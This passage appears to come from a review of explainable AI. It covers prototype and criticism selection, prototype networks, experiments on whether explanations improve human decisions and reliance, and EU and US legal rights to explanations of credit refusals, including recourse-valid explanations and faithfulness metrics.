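| Two prototypes | Resemblance to the collection | Duplication | Score |
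|---|---|---|---|
| One employee from each group | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One employee and one self-employed person | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two employees from the same group | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The software picks one employee from each group. A regulator who saw only these two would not know that the bank lends to self-employed people.

To find criticisms, the software calculates a witness function for each case, which is the case's average similarity to the whole collection minus its average similarity to the prototypes. This is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the self-employed borrowers and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for the employees. The prototypes misrepresent the collection most where the value is furthest from zero, so the software would show a self-employed borrower as a criticism. An extra term keeps it from choosing several similar criticisms.

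For photographs of dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, dogs in motion and a black-and-white picture. Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study that asked people to assign a new photograph to one of six groups, such as types of fox. People got 87.5% right when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and about 55% with either randomly chosen pictures or all the pictures. Adding criticisms to the prototypes raised the average time per question from 1.04 minutes to 1.37. In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) questions the size of the study, which had only three or four participants. With so few people, the difference between 87.5% and 75% is very weak evidence that criticisms help.

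The regulator also needs to know what these examples represent. If the kernel compares the entries in the records, the prototypes describe the bank's customers and would be the same whatever model the bank used. Kim and colleagues left kernels that depend on a model to future work. One way to build such a kernel is now available in DEEL's *MMDCritic* software, which can compare cases by their activations in a chosen layer of a network. The prototypes then represent groups of cases that the network treats alike. If the self-employed borrowers were grouped with the employees with large debts, the regulator would have reason to investigate the model.

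### Networks that decide by comparison

Every method so far uses examples to explain a model that makes its decisions in some other way. Developers can instead build a network that classifies each input by comparing it with examples it has learned, so the comparison is part of the calculation. People often summarize this reasoning as *this looks like that*.

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) presents an early design, in which a network turns an image into an internal representation and classifies it by its distances from stored prototypes. Each prototype resembles the representation of a training image. The network classifies a handwritten 3 as a 3 because the image is close to a prototypical 3. An untidy 9 may be close to prototypes of both 4 and 9, so the user can see that the classification is uncertain and what the likely alternative is.

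Prototype networks avoid one weakness of post hoc examples. When a bank searches for an applicant's neighbours after the decision, a different search might have found different people without changing the decision. In a prototype network, the decision depends on the distances to the prototypes, so an explanation that shows the user those distances is faithful to that step.

An explanation that shows a similar example may not be faithful in the way the user takes it to be. She sees two pictures and assumes that they match in the respects she notices, such as the shape of a bird's beak. But the network measured the distance between two lists of activations, which training shaped largely to make its classifications accurate. Two images can be close by this measure because of things no person would notice, such as lighting or background texture. Koh and Liang's fish classifier was not a prototype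 network, but it illustrates the gap between human and machine similarity, since training images of dogs that looked nothing like the fish helped it classify the fish.

Building the comparison into the network therefore doesn't show how the two cases are alike, which borrower B's record also left out. Suppose a lender's prototype network refuses an applicant because she is close to a prototype who defaulted. She can be sure that this closeness contributed to the refusal, but she can't tell whether it came from her debts or her address. The lender could find out by changing only the address in her application and measuring the distance again.

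## Do explanations improve people's understanding and decisions?

A loan officer can misread an accurate explanation, skip it, or accept a bad prediction because of it. Supporters of the pragmatic view claim that explanations can give people enough understanding for their purposes, but only experiments can show whether they do. Researchers have run dozens of experiments, but the results are hard to compare because the studies often measure different things.

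### Four measures of success

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure. Researchers ask people how clear, detailed or helpful they found an explanation. High ratings don't support a pragmatic claim, because people can feel that they understand a model and still draw the wrong conclusions about it. Participants in Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments overestimated their understanding of judges in much the same way.

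Páez favours another measure, whether people can predict the model's output in new cases. An applicant needs this ability to work out whether paying off a debt would get her the loan, and a regulator needs it to foresee how the model will treat other people.

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It matters most to people who can overrule the model, like the loan officer. The usual worry is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

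The accuracy of the final decision matters to the people it affects, such as the patient or the bank. An explanation deserves credit only for what it adds to the prediction alone, so a good experiment has to separate their effects. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this by revealing the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision.

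Explanations can make decisions more accurate even while people get worse at spotting the model's mistakes. Suppose the loan officer decides 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, he follows the model in 70 of the 80 cases where it is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. He decides the opposite way in the rest, so he gets 70 + 8 = 78 right. With explanations, he follows the model in 78 of the 80 cases and 18 of the 20, so he gets 78 + 2 = 80 right, but he catches only two of the model's mistakes instead of eight. If the model were right about only 40 of the 100 applications and he followed it at the same rates, explanations would reduce his correct decisions from 59 to 45.

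| Correct decisions out of 100 | Model right 80 times | Model right 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 78 | 59 |
| With explanations | 80 | 45 |

Reliance scores also include some luck, because most experiments count following a model's advice as appropriate only if the advice turns out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications for which the model gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this definition, an officer who follows the advice both times has relied on the model appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although he couldn't tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge whether he follows the model when it is more likely than he is to be right.

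### Experiments before 2025

The early results were discouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reviewed earlier experiments for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. In every experiment, people helped by the AI did worse than the AI alone, so none had achieved it.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who saw only a model's predictions with people who also saw explanations, using two real datasets. The predictions generally made people's decisions more accurate, but the evidence that explanations improved accuracy further was inconclusive. The study was large enough to detect a useful effect, and participants made enough mistakes to leave room for improvement.

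A later review, *Explain To Decide* (2023), reported that explanations made decisions less accurate when the AI was wrong. Fok and Weld cite evidence that even a poor explanation can increase people's trust. Researchers have since compared different kinds of explanation, timed how long people spend on them, and tested what people infer from them.

### Liking an explanation and deciding well

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, measured both satisfaction and decisions. They studied predictive process monitoring, which uses the records of an unfinished business process to forecast how it will end. The process was a loan application at a Dutch financial institution. Each of the 179 participants judged four applications, two that the model had predicted correctly and two wrongly. Participants decided once after seeing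 the prediction, and again after seeing an if-then rule, a counterfactual or feature scores from LIME.

Participants were most satisfied with the rules and least satisfied with the counterfactuals, so a bank that chose its explanations by customer survey would have picked the rules. But the rules made no measurable difference to participants' decisions, while people who saw counterfactuals got 0.31 more decisions right out of four (*p* = 0.002). That is an effect of 0.425 standard deviations, a little below the 0.5 that researchers conventionally call medium.

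Chae and colleagues also told half of the participants that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that the same model was 63% accurate. Before seeing any explanation, people told the higher figure made slightly fewer correct decisions. Counterfactuals clearly helped only those told the lower figure. The researchers suggest that doubtful people read explanations more critically. However, the model was right in only two of the four cases, so the lower figure was also less misleading.

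The result for counterfactuals needs to be replicated, because the published numbers are inconsistent. When the model's prediction is correct, a participant can score one point for a correct decision and another for agreeing with the model. When the prediction is wrong, she can score only one of these points. Two of the four predictions were correct, so her total over the four cases can be at most six. However, the group that improved most averaged 2.84 correct decisions and 3.48 agreements, for a total of 6.32. Unless the researchers scored the answers in some way they don't describe, at least one of these figures is wrong.

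Only 7% of papers that propose a counterfactual method include a user evaluation, according to a review cited in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026). Most rely on quality metrics that a computer can calculate, such as how many features the counterfactual changes and how far it is from the original case.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these metrics with ratings from 167 people. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Across all 85, only the trust score had a detectable relationship with the ratings. It compares how close the counterfactual is to known cases of the predicted class and to cases of other classes. Its correlation with the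 ratings was 0.307, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1. For some metrics, the correlation had opposite signs for mushrooms and obesity, and combining metrics didn't reliably improve the match.

The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals on each topic, so it could have missed moderate relationships within a topic. It also tested the metrics only against people's opinions. A counterfactual with few changes might still help an applicant more than she realises, but testing that would require a different experiment.

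### Predicting the model

Röber and colleagues randomly divided 236 people into four groups and asked them to predict a model's output. One group saw no explanation, while the other three saw either SHAP feature scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives a single changed value for each feature, such as debts of £4,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as £3,500 to £4,500, similar to the ranges on Günther and colleagues' Explanation Cards.

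The model estimated the prices of Dutch houses. Participants first saw 20 houses, each with the model's prediction and, if their group received one, an explanation, and guessed the true price. They then saw 20 new houses without the prediction or explanation, and guessed both the true price and what the model would predict. Although participants received feedback after every house, no group predicted the model's output measurably better than any other.

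In the first task, people who saw interval counterfactuals made smaller errors in estimating the true price than people who saw no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the researchers' adjusted scale (*p* < 0.05). Feature scores and point counterfactuals had no reliable effect. Röber and colleagues interpret the improvement as better understanding of the model, but participants could see the model's prediction and could have improved their guesses just by staying closer to it. The researchers also call interval counterfactuals superior to the other two kinds of explanation, although the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

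People may fail to predict a model because they draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a chart of individual conditional expectation (ICE), which shows how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, the researchers asked:

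- which features had affected the score most
- whether a given feature had raised or lowered it
- what would happen if that feature increased
- what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50

None of the explanations was enough to answer all four questions, but participants rarely noticed. Four of the nine participants used feature scores to decide which way a feature should change, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unsafe. Seven assumed that the features that differed in the counterfactual had mattered most. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape or steepness of its ICE curve.

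Showing people all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant inferred the most important features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP scores seemed to match, and concluded that the curves had been the right way to judge importance.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each person studied either SHAP scores or ICE charts for two applicants, then answered ten questions about two others. Six of the questions could not be answered from the explanations, so the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants had only the explanation and a brief note on what it meant. Others could first question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation didn't contain what they were asking for. A fuller version also gave them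 a different explanation that did.

| Support before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP scores | Unanswerable questions recognised, ICE charts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Nobody could use the chatbot during the test, so participants must have learned something they could apply without it. They also did better on the questions that the explanations could answer, so they had not simply got into the habit of answering "cannot tell". For SHAP scores, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the fuller chatbot. However, the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, so extra practice may account for some of the improvement.

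These results support the idea behind Explanation Cards, that an explanation should come with a statement of what readers may conclude from it. But satisfaction ratings could discourage banks from including such a statement. People who used a chatbot to learn only about the limits of SHAP scores understood the scores better than people who had no chatbot, but rated them as less detailed.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad

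*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that people often don't read explanations carefully. This makes over-reliance harder to prevent. The 283 participants in the analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw feature scores as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written description.

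The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, asking people to choose the wrong answer to show they were paying attention. Of the participants who received it, 87% missed it. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it. The researchers later decided they had hidden it too well, so the result doesn't show that people never read explanations. But the timing data also suggest that people skim when they see no reason to doubt themselves, since participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their first choice.

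This is a problem for any bank that relies on its staff to catch mistakes. If the model is biased in the same way as the officer, he will agree with its output and have little reason to read the explanation that might have revealed the bias.

When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%.

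The explanation's format also had a large effect on how persuasive it was. All three formats conveyed the same kind of information, but only the bar charts and written descriptions made people significantly more likely to switch. Among people with no experience of AI, written descriptions led 77% to switch when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the descriptions were persuasive but hardly helped people tell good advice from bad. Among people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and didn't run a statistical test on this breakdown, so it needs further research.

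*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, shows how an average can hide this problem. The AI drew on several kinds of data. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the increase as evidence that people had learned to tell right advice from wrong. As with the imaginary loan officer, following a mostly accurate model more often may be enough to produce a gain.

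Röber and colleagues found a similar effect when they let people choose between making their own estimate and leaving it to the model. Interval counterfactuals made participants choose the model more often, unless some of the house's details were hidden. Choosing the model was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers used only one model, so they don't know whether interval counterfactuals would also lead people to trust a bad one.

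An older remedy for over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. The remedy may have a drawback, since Spillner and colleagues found that people who had thought longer about their first choice were less willing to change it.

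### Comparing formats

Few experiments compare examples directly with rules or feature scores. In the 2021 experiment that Páez uses against counterfactuals, van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples and found that both persuaded people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong. An earlier experiment that Fok and Weld list compared prototypes with maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier. Neither helped people and the classifier do better together than either did alone. In another experiment on their list, people and the AI did better together than either did alone when people saw the nearest training images, but also when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

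Examples did better in two experiments described earlier, but only when paired with highlights that marked the matching parts of two images or with the traced adjustments of Comparables XAI.

In the latest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. In one comparison, with 4,589 participants, people who saw predictions with explanations did better than people with no support. In the other, with 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who saw predictions alone. Feature attribution, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller.

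An average over so many tasks can hide that explanations work well in some settings and badly in others. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such differences in 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. That analysis had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, whether or not the people saw explanations. Berger and colleagues separated the experiments where participants learned the correct answer after each case from those where they didn't.

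They measured, in standard deviations, how much better or worse the combination performed than the better partner alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

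The positive estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without it. No study in the collection varied feedback within a single experiment, so the difference may have other causes. Still, a lack of feedback is a plausible reason for some of the disappointing results. In most of these experiments, participants saw about 30 cases and never found out whether the model had been right, so they had little chance to learn which explanations went with bad advice.

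### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations often fail because they improve a decision only to the extent that they let the person verify the model's answer.

Their clearest example is a maze. The user has to decide whether to believe an AI's answer that there is a way through. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the answer if the route works and solves the maze herself if it doesn't. She and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

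The check can confirm that there is a way through the maze but can't rule one out, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. Its usefulness also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest, a route to that exit doesn't help much, since the user would still have to find the routes to the other two.

Highlighting the text that supports an AI's answer can make the answer easy to check in one task but not in another. If the AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that says so, the user can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it classifies a film review as favourable and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

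Fok and Weld give two reasons why users can rarely tell whether a model's answer is correct by looking at its reasoning. The model may reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason, so the explanation looks fine. It may also reach a correct answer for a bad reason. The user may then reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem herself.

They support the argument with a table of 29 tests from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of these tests, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three it also did so without an explanation, when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

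The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the studies' results were published. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, while most of the failures came from tasks such as predicting crime, income or loan repayment. The type of task might account for the difference just as well as the type of explanation does. Later experiments are a better test because they were run after the theory was proposed.

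Most of the later results fit the theory. The written feature scores in Spillner and colleagues' study gave people no way to check whether a student would drop out, and people without experience of AI followed good and bad advice almost equally often. The theory can also explain why marking the matching parts of two images helps, since people can look at both and see whether they match. It also explains Haag's finding about formats, because whether a person can check an answer doesn't depend on whether the explanation is a feature score, a counterfactual or an example.

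The improvement in price estimates that Röber and colleagues found conflicts less with Fok and Weld's argument than it seems to. Although an interval counterfactual doesn't let anyone check the price of a house, Fok and Weld accept that people may do better when an explanation persuades them to follow a model that is more accurate than they are. Guo and colleagues likewise found that explanations helped people spot fake reviews. According to Fok and Weld's table, people working with the AI on that task still didn't outperform whichever of the two did better alone.

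The improvement that Chae and colleagues found with counterfactuals is harder to explain. Participants made better decisions even though half of the predictions were wrong and they had no way to check what had happened to an application. A counterfactual might have helped by revealing a flaw in the model, for example by showing that an irrelevant detail would have reversed the decision. Fok and Weld allow for this but expect it to be rare. The result is weak evidence against their view because of the problem with the published figures.

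Berger and colleagues' findings suggest a broader version of the theory. A person who learns the correct answer after each case can check the model over time, even if she can't check each answer when she gets it. She may notice that its advice is usually bad when the explanation mentions a certain feature, and be more careful the next time it does. A bank could let its officers practice this on old loans whose outcomes it knows. New loans would be harder to learn from, because a borrower may take years to default.

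The theory covers only people deciding whether to accept a model's answer in a particular case. Fok and Weld say it hardly matters for this purpose whether an explanation is faithful. If a route through a maze works, for example, the user doesn't need to know how the AI found it. Fok and Weld exclude developers looking for faults and regulators carrying out audits, who may need a faithful account of the model even if it doesn't help them judge a single case. An applicant who suspects discrimination may need one too.

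Even the loan officer can check some of the grounds for a prediction, which is more than the theory might suggest. He can't verify that an applicant will default, but if the explanation gives three late payments as the main reason for a refusal, he can look them up and may find that they belong to someone else with the same name.

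## What must a person refused by an automated system be told?

Some people have a legal right to know why an automated system refused them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that right includes in the EU. The case concerned a refused mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

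An Austrian phone operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the court judgment as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information.

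The agency had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the agency disclosed nothing further, and the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information. She went back to court. The information was also hard to believe, because it showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator would not trust her to pay €10 a month.

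The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency had to disclose much more: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of entries that receive the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

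The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. In its view, the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view on a fully automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. Even if the calculation is complex, the agency has to explain briefly and in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used.

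Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court agrees with the pragmatists on this point. It added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

A single counterfactual may still not meet the judgment's requirements. If a bank tells a refused applicant that she would have passed with debts of £4,000, she learns that it used her debts but not whether it used her address. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

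The word "actually" also makes the requirement stricter, because it rules out a plausible account of some other calculation. If the real profiling produced a worse result than the "equal weighting" the agency described to CK, the agency has to explain the difference.

CK can't easily check such an explanation herself. She has a separate right to see whether the data about her are correct, but the other people's scores that the expert wanted to give her are private, and the agency calls its method a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company claiming such protection must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

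The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer reads the application and makes the decision himself, the applicant may have no right to this explanation, even if a model's score influenced him.

### "Principal reasons" in US credit law

American lenders have a narrower duty that also covers human decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe" factors the lender actually considered or scored. A loan officer who decides by judgement must name factors he actually reviewed.

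The notice can be very short. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hadn't lived there long enough, because it need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. The lender must name the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, notes that a lender can't just say that she missed the qualifying score. The woman whose score was 0.794 might receive a notice that said "debts" and "late payments". She would know which entries to check for errors, but not that debts of £4,000 would have been low enough.

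Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the reasons. The CFPB accepts one method that compares the applicant with people who barely passed and another that compares her with all applicants. Suppose she gets 10 points for her debts and 15 for her late payments on a scorecard where more points are better. People who barely passed average 30 and 25, while all applicants average 28 and 40. She falls furthest behind the first group on debts (20 points, against 10 for late payments) and furthest behind the second on late payments (25 points, against 18 for debts). If the notice had room for only one reason, the lender could lawfully give either, depending on the method it used.

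The duty remains despite several recent changes to the rules around it. The CFPB had told lenders using AI, in a circular, that they could not pick inaccurate reasons from its sample checklist. It withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the withdrawal did not change the law or the official interpretation.

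Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. They do not change the notices, but they reduce what an applicant can do with one. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, under which a neutral rule could count as discrimination because of its effects on a group. An applicant can still complain that a lender treated her differently because of her race, but she can no longer use Regulation B to complain merely that "length of residence" excludes more people of her race than others.

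### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies when someone bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the person affected faces legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A loan officer's use of the bank's model could therefore fall under Article 86 even where the ruling in CK's case does not apply.

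It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that summer, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, emphasizes that the general date stayed the same and only certain duties and types of system got more time. On that reading, the right may already exist, but it refers to a class of systems whose rules don't yet apply. Until December 2027, an applicant refused by a model without human involvement has a safer claim under the GDPR.

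| Rule | Refusals it covers | What the applicant must learn | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In force |
| Regulation B | Refusals of credit by a person or a model | The principal reasons | In force |
| Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear until 2 December 2027 |

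### When a true reason is bad advice

An applicant can receive a true reason for a refusal, act on it, and be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the US. The rules exclude families who have net assets above $100,000 or who own a home suitable for them to live in, and both exclusions apply to this family. Gemma-4-12B, a language model from Google, was given the rules and the application, and explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. That is true, and the model cited the correct regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

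Arunkumar proposes a test that this explanation fails. An explanation is *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while everything else stays the same. Changing the request doesn't count, because a student who wants a particular grant doesn't get it by applying for a different one.

Let *x* be the application and Δ the facts that the explanation cites, except those that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if the system would approve some application *y* that differs from *x* only in Δ.

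The rules alone show when one reason will be enough. Here a reason is a smallest set of facts that, together with the request, guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. The applicant has to break every such set, because any that remains will sink her application. An explanation is therefore recourse-valid exactly when

Δ ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every reason *R*,

meaning that it cites at least one changeable fact from each reason. It follows that an explanation citing a single reason works only if that reason shares a fact with all the others.

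The family's two reasons, assets and the home, have nothing in common, so citing only one is not enough. Now suppose a lender refuses anyone who has large debts and a recent late payment, and also anyone who has large debts and less than a year in their job. An applicant with all three problems has two reasons against her, and both include her debts. If the lender cites "large debts and a recent late payment", she can pay off the debts and be approved, so the explanation is recourse-valid. But if she keeps her debts and waits until the late payment is no longer recent, the lender will still refuse her while she has less than a year in her job.

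Arunkumar wrote programs for seven sets of rules, four that control access to computer systems and three that decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact and any of them was enough. The figures weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how many real families have several reasons against them.

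### What language models told applicants

Arunkumar then had 20 language models explain 210 refusals, nearly all of which had several reasons the applicant would need to overcome. The five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time. The 11 smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. The models did worse on refusals with more reasons.

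| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | The same models, asked to name every rule | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

Checking the explanations for accuracy did not reveal the problem. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% would still have left an applicant who acted on them refused. Checking whether an explanation named a rule that had really applied was no better than chance at predicting whether it gave recourse. Arunkumar also used language models as judges. They gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated an explanation that gave recourse above one that didn't about 97% of the time, but another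 judge did so only 67% of the time.

Asking for every rule helped, as the table shows, but asking three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what would need to change did not. When Arunkumar applied the changes these models proposed, the system approved only 17% to 21% of the requests. The three models did best when Arunkumar gave them a complete list of reasons, worked out from the rules, and asked them to explain each one.

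Some applicants can't change the result. In the public housing rules, 86% of the combinations with several reasons included a bar the applicant couldn't remove, such as a lifetime requirement to register as a sex offender. An honest letter would tell them so, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models do.

The study used written rules and simulated readers with other language models, so it doesn't show how real applicants would act. Credit scores also differ from a list of minimum requirements, because a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Even so, a lender can run the same test on an opaque model by changing the entries it plans to cite and checking whether any combination of changes would get the applicant approved. Arunkumar notes that a US notice can follow the advice to give no more than four reasons and still be useless to someone with a fifth. The lender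 could at least warn that applicant that other reasons remain.

### Faithful by which measure?

Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A lender therefore can't settle which reasons to give for a refusal just by having software pick the most faithful explanation.

In one example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Resetting one feature to a neutral value lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three feature attributions, here called A, B and C, are candidate explanations of the score.

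A measure called infidelity tests whether the attribution predicts those four drops. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's score is lost when only the two features with the highest attributions are kept. Comprehensiveness measures the loss when those two features are removed instead, on the view that a good explanation names the features whose removal lowers the score most.

| Attribution | Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost with only the top two kept (lower is better) | Score lost with the top two removed (higher is better) |
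|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one measure, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three in opposite orders. This can happen because the features interact. Resetting the first feature lowers the score by 12 points when the other three are in place, but the first two features on their own produce a score of only 1.

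Each of these measures tests a different claim, such as "these features were enough for the result" or "the result depended on these features", so Shanklin and colleagues don't regard any of them as a faulty version of another. An attribution doesn't specify which claim is meant, so someone has to decide based on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg asked how faithful an explanation needs to be for a given task, but answering that requires first knowing what it should be faithful about.

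### Choosing the reasons for a credit notice

The US Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit in order to discourage discrimination, show applicants where they fell short and help them correct mistakes. These aims narrow the choice of explanation. Shanklin and colleagues use them to assess a method for selecting reasons proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The method is a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with one approved profile instead of the average person and names the groups of features that contribute most to the difference.

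A notice is meant to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing her with a profile close to the cut-off. The researchers' method allows this, but their illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every feature. Comparing her with someone that strong could draw attention to weaknesses that many approved borrowers share.

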